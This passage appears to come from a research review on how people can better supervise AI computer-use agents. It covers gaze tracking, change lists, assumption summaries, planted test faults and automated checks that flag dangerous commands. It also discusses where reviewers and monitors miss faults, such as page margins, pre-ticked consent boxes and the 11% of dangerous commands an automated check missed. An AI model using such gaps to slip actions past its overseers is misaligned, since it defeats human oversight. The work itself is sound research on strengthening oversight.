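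These results are a good reason not to assume that a coverage map works, but they are less decisive about regions that people habitually ignore. In the one experiment by Drew and Williams that showed a benefit, the target was in one of the ten least-viewed cells on only about 8% of the trials that had a target. Without feedback, people missed 29% of targets, so most misses were probably in places they had already looked at. The targets also appeared at random, whereas a shop can put its box where few people look. Drew and Williams acknowledge that their feedback might be more useful in a task with more search errors. Nobody seems to have tried it on web pages with faults in the margins.

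### Alerts for what the reviewer hasn't caught up with

A system for pilots uses gaze differently, by comparing what a person last saw with what the display shows now. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, calculate an "awareness deviation" for each value on the display:

*A* = 1 − exp(−|*d*|/*c*)

Here *d* is the difference between the current value and the value the pilot last saw, and *c* is a difference that counts as large. The system speaks an alert, such as "altitude", if *A* stays above 0.6 for a set time. For speed, *c* was 30 knots, so the system spoke an alert once the speed had drifted about 27 knots from what the pilot last saw and stayed there for two seconds.

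Ten pilots flew a simulator for half an hour without alerts and then half an hour with them. On average, they noticed new messages after 3.2 seconds with alerts and 7.9 without, mainly because there were fewer very long delays. With alerts, they also held their speed better but followed their route slightly less accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone flew with the alerts second. The system also gave alerts when nothing was wrong, which made the pilots trust it less. Schwerd and Schulte describe an earlier gaze-based cockpit system that redirected pilots' attention but didn't improve their performance.

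At the checkout, a similar system could detect that the total had changed from £4.99 to £9.49 since the user last looked, without needing the correct total. But the box was ticked from the start, so the system would have no change to report. It could mark anything the user had never looked at as unknown, but it would then have the same weaknesses as a coverage map.

*Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, by Durant, Wilkins and colleagues, addresses warnings that appear where nobody is looking. Their software monitors simulated cockpit tasks, such as keeping fuel tanks at the right level. If a task needs attention and the user hasn't looked at it within a short grace period, the software can outline the task or show an arrow pointing to it from where the user is looking. It shows one prompt at a time and removes it once the user looks at the task.

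So far, it has been tested only on simulated users. Two of them were programmed to move to another task only when prompted, so their results can't show that the prompts would help real people. The simulations also suggested that users may do worse if they abandon an unfinished task to follow a prompt. The software also has to detect that a task is failing, and an agent company wouldn't have that information about the ticked box.

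Gaze recording has become cheaper. Jianu and colleagues describe high-quality trackers as affordable, and *GazeCopilot* (2025) points to methods that use ordinary webcams and phone cameras. Small print is still a problem, because even the four-camera system in the pilots' simulator was off by an average of one degree, about a centimetre at desk distance.

Privacy may be a harder problem than price. *GazeCopilot* warns that gaze data can reveal people's intentions, their emotional state and what they are working on. A gaze recording of someone supervising a shopping agent would show which products they lingered over, information that would interest advertisers. A company could reduce the risk by analysing gaze on the user's own computer and keeping only a list of unseen items.

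### Changes between screenshots

People often miss a change in a scene if they glance away while it happens or are attending to something else, which psychologists call change blindness. A sudden change normally attracts the eye, but when an agent clicks and a new page loads, everything changes at once and nothing draws the eye to the number that matters. Someone who reviews a finished run has to compare each screenshot with their memory of the previous one.

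In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John tested ways to help people notice changes after an interruption. Students watched a simulated airspace with up to 40 aircraft and reported threatening changes, such as a new course. With only the map, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes.

The most effective tool was a table with one row for each change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and people could sort the rows by time, aircraft or type of change. On the crowded map, people identified changes 80% faster with the table than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with red circles around every aircraft that had changed. The circles quickly cluttered the map and all looked alike.

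In a second experiment, people returning from an interruption could watch a replay, at 20 times normal speed, of what they had missed. They caught 60% of the changes, the same as with no replay. Marking the changes during the replay raised that to nearly 80%, and the linked table raised it to 100%. This result matters for the design of review windows because replay is an obvious feature to offer a user who has left an agent running.

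These tests of the table took place under favourable conditions, though. Its inventors ran both experiments and set aside the question of how software would decide which changes mattered. When another team added the table to a broader air-defence task, where spotting changes was only part of the job, operators became more likely to miss changes. A user who also has to judge prices and read messages from the agent may be closer to the situation of those operators.

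An agent company could build such a table by comparing the text and form fields in successive screenshots. Each row, such as "Bin bags: quantity 1 → 2", would link to the right spot on the screenshot. Comparing pixels would work poorly, since scrolling by one line changes most of the picture. A hostile shop could hide the important row among others by adding a countdown clock and rotating offers to its page, so the user would need a way to filter out the rows these create.

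A list of changes would also leave out the ticked box, because the box was already ticked and the agent didn't change it. To catch it, the company would need to list everything the order is about to send, including settings the agent never touched. The browser usually holds these values just before the order goes through. That list would show a ticked box wherever the shop had put it, but not a consent that the shop assumes when someone orders.

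### Moving the details to where people look

If users look at the total before approving, the company can put the consent line next to the total in its own approval prompt. In the invented four-region checkout, reviewers caught 90% of faults in the order summary and 10% in the margin, so the potential gain is large. The real gain would be smaller, because each line added to the prompt takes attention from the others.

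The prompt also has to appear where people look. As with warnings, showing it when the agent stops before payment seems better than keeping it in a permanent side panel.

The company should copy the shop's own words or show a cropped picture of the line, because a summary such as "standard preferences accepted" could repeat the agent's mistake. But copying the line also reproduces any misleading wording, so this method addresses search errors but does little about decision errors.

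### Checking a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested review designs on records from a real computer-use agent. In their first study, 12 people supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

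The aquarium's website also had a checkbox, which visitors had to tick to get the price for Washington residents. The agent left it empty. Only two people noticed that the agent had treated them as non-residents, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a "specification", which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The flowchart may also have done badly because it showed the agent's steps, which can be sensible even when the agent has misread a price. Several people explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

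For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Another 12 people judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
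| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the reported averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer, while two people did so with the ordinary one.

People therefore caught errors somewhat faster but were no better at catching them, and they were more confident when they failed. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. That rise is still worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to check again.

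A likely explanation is that the design showed a green tick beside each requirement marked as complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. The researchers wrote these notes by hand to imitate an automatic system's output. One participant objected that the system seemed "100% confident". Leaving each requirement blank until the reviewer had opened the evidence might avoid some of this, but that design is untested.

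Participants could also use a browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, since someone who looks up the price again doesn't depend on either one. Several participants said they wouldn't repeat the task in everyday life.

The list of assumptions is the most promising part for the checkout. A line such as "Assumed you agree to share your details" would make the agent's inaction visible to the user. But the agent can only list an assumption if it realises it made one. Two participants were suspicious when the list was short, which seems sensible.

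### Planting faults to test the reviewer

Airports can measure screeners' attention without an eye tracker. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it as if it were real. The software then tells the screener that it was a test, and supervisors can see how many test items each person has caught.

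This measures how often screeners miss items. When a screener lets a bag through, nobody usually finds out whether it contained a weapon, but the software records every item it adds. The score applies only to the kinds of item in the software's library, and only if screeners can't recognise a planted picture by its appearance.

It is harder to show that the tests make people better at catching real threats, because real threats are rare, which is also why the tests are needed. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Wolfe's laboratory. According to Peltier and Becker's summary, only one technique in seven experiments made people find more rare targets. It mixed blocks of searches in which targets were rare with blocks in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. People also raised more false alarms and got no better at telling targets from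 other objects, so the practice had mainly made them readier to say "yes".

That would still be useful at a checkout, where a false alarm may waste only a few seconds. It also suggests that companies should plant faults in short bursts. Suppose one order in 1,000 has a real fault and the company adds a fake one to every fiftieth order. Faults would then appear in about 2% of orders, and people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed 31% of tools at that rate. A brief practice session with many faults and immediate feedback is closer to what worked.

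An agent company could test reviewers by drawing a fake ticked box in their view of the shop's page. The page itself wouldn't change, so approving the fake would do no harm. Anthropic did much the same when it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such prompt, so the experiment measured how well people caught dangerous commands but couldn't show whether regular tests would make them better at it.

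Planted faults could also show how well people check each region, including the margin, but this takes many tests. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Few people approve enough orders at home for a precise individual score, so a company would do better to pool results across people or test a paid panel.

Planting faults also reduces trust. Users who know that the company sometimes shows them false pages may dismiss a real fault as another test. The planted faults will also be limited to tricks the company already knows, and a hostile shop can invent new ones.

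Peltier and Becker say they have had more success with tests that identify people who are good at finding rare targets. Ann Speed's airport study is less encouraging, because no test in it predicted screeners' accuracy well. In any case, a company can't choose who uses its shopping agent.

### Fixed routines and second readers

With a fixed search routine, the reviewer checks the screen in a set order, such as the items, the total, the address and then each edge of the page. According to the search formula from factory inspection, the reviewer should find the box sooner on average this way than by looking around without a plan. A routine is also a simple way to spread time more evenly across regions, which helps against a shop that puts the box in the least-watched one.

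Drew and Williams cite evidence that systematic searchers tend to miss less, and that good baggage screeners spend a more consistent amount of time on each bag. But careful people may already be more systematic, so this doesn't show that imposing a routine on other people would help them. Donovan and colleagues cite work in which radiographers scanned chest X-rays in a more regimented way than radiologists, who skipped some regions, though the two groups could reach similar accuracy.

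Forcing the pace of a search can make it less effective. When Peltier and Becker uncovered pictures one cell at a time in reading order, people were much worse at finding Waldo than when they searched freely. They had about half a second before the next cell cleared, which may have rushed them past him. A routine for agent review should therefore set the order but let reviewers stay on each region as long as they need and go back to earlier ones.

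A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers with the same habits check the invented checkout independently. Together they would catch 99% of faults in the order summary, up from 90% for one reviewer, but only 19% in the margin, up from 10%. A company adding a second reviewer would gain more by asking that person to check the edges of the page and the consent settings.

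Showing one reviewer where another has looked might help them divide the work. *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules* (Litchfield, Ball and colleagues, 2010) found that radiographers did better when they could see where someone else had looked. To catch neglected regions, though, the second reviewer needs to know where the first didn't look, and nobody seems to have tested showing them this. Either reviewer may also be less careful because the other is there, much as people covered less of a mammogram when they knew that software would mark it afterwards.

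### Reviewing plans, or only the doubtful cases

A company could also give people fewer things to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a stream of approval requests produces "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, plan-based strategies reduced problematic actions more reliably than they improved people's ability to catch them.

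A plan can set a rule for pages that nobody has seen yet, such as "refuse all optional consents", but it can't show that the agent followed the rule. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers because the steps looked sensible. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to prevent known problems, but a poor substitute for checking the order before payment.

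The other option is an automated check that sends people only the doubtful cases. People would then get far fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one, as the figures from Anthropic's coding agent suggested, but they would never see the faults the check missed.

Spot checks are a weak remedy for that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses 11% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 9,000 unflagged commands, on average, to find one that it missed. Planting faults takes much less work and tests the check and the reviewer together, as long as the faults resemble what an attacker would try.

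| Method | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Tested on agent screens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage feedback | Never looking at a region | Eleven comparisons by Drew and Williams and Peltier and Becker found little reliable benefit and some harm | No |
| Gaze-based alerts | Missing a change since the last look | Ten pilots noticed messages sooner, but practice may explain part of the gain | No |
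| Linked list of changes | Change blindness | People caught 100% of changes, against 60% unaided, but did worse with it in a busier task | No |
| Moving details into the prompt | Looking in the wrong place | Indirect, from studies of where people look | No |
| Requirements and assumptions beside the record | Missing errors in a long record | Twelve people caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one | Yes, on finished runs |
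| Planted faults | Unknown miss rates and low expectation of faults | Blocks of common targets raised both detection and false alarms | Once, with a single dangerous command per tester |
| Fixed search routine | Uneven search | Systematic searchers miss less, but a forced pace did harm | No |
| Second reader | One person's random misses | Radiographers improved when they saw where someone else had looked | No |
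| Reviewing plans | Too many small approvals, and foreseeable faults | Fewer problematic actions among 48 people, with less effect on catching them | Yes |
| Sending people only doubtful cases | Rarity and repetition | An automated check caught 89% of planted commands | The check, yes; people reviewing only its flagged cases, no |
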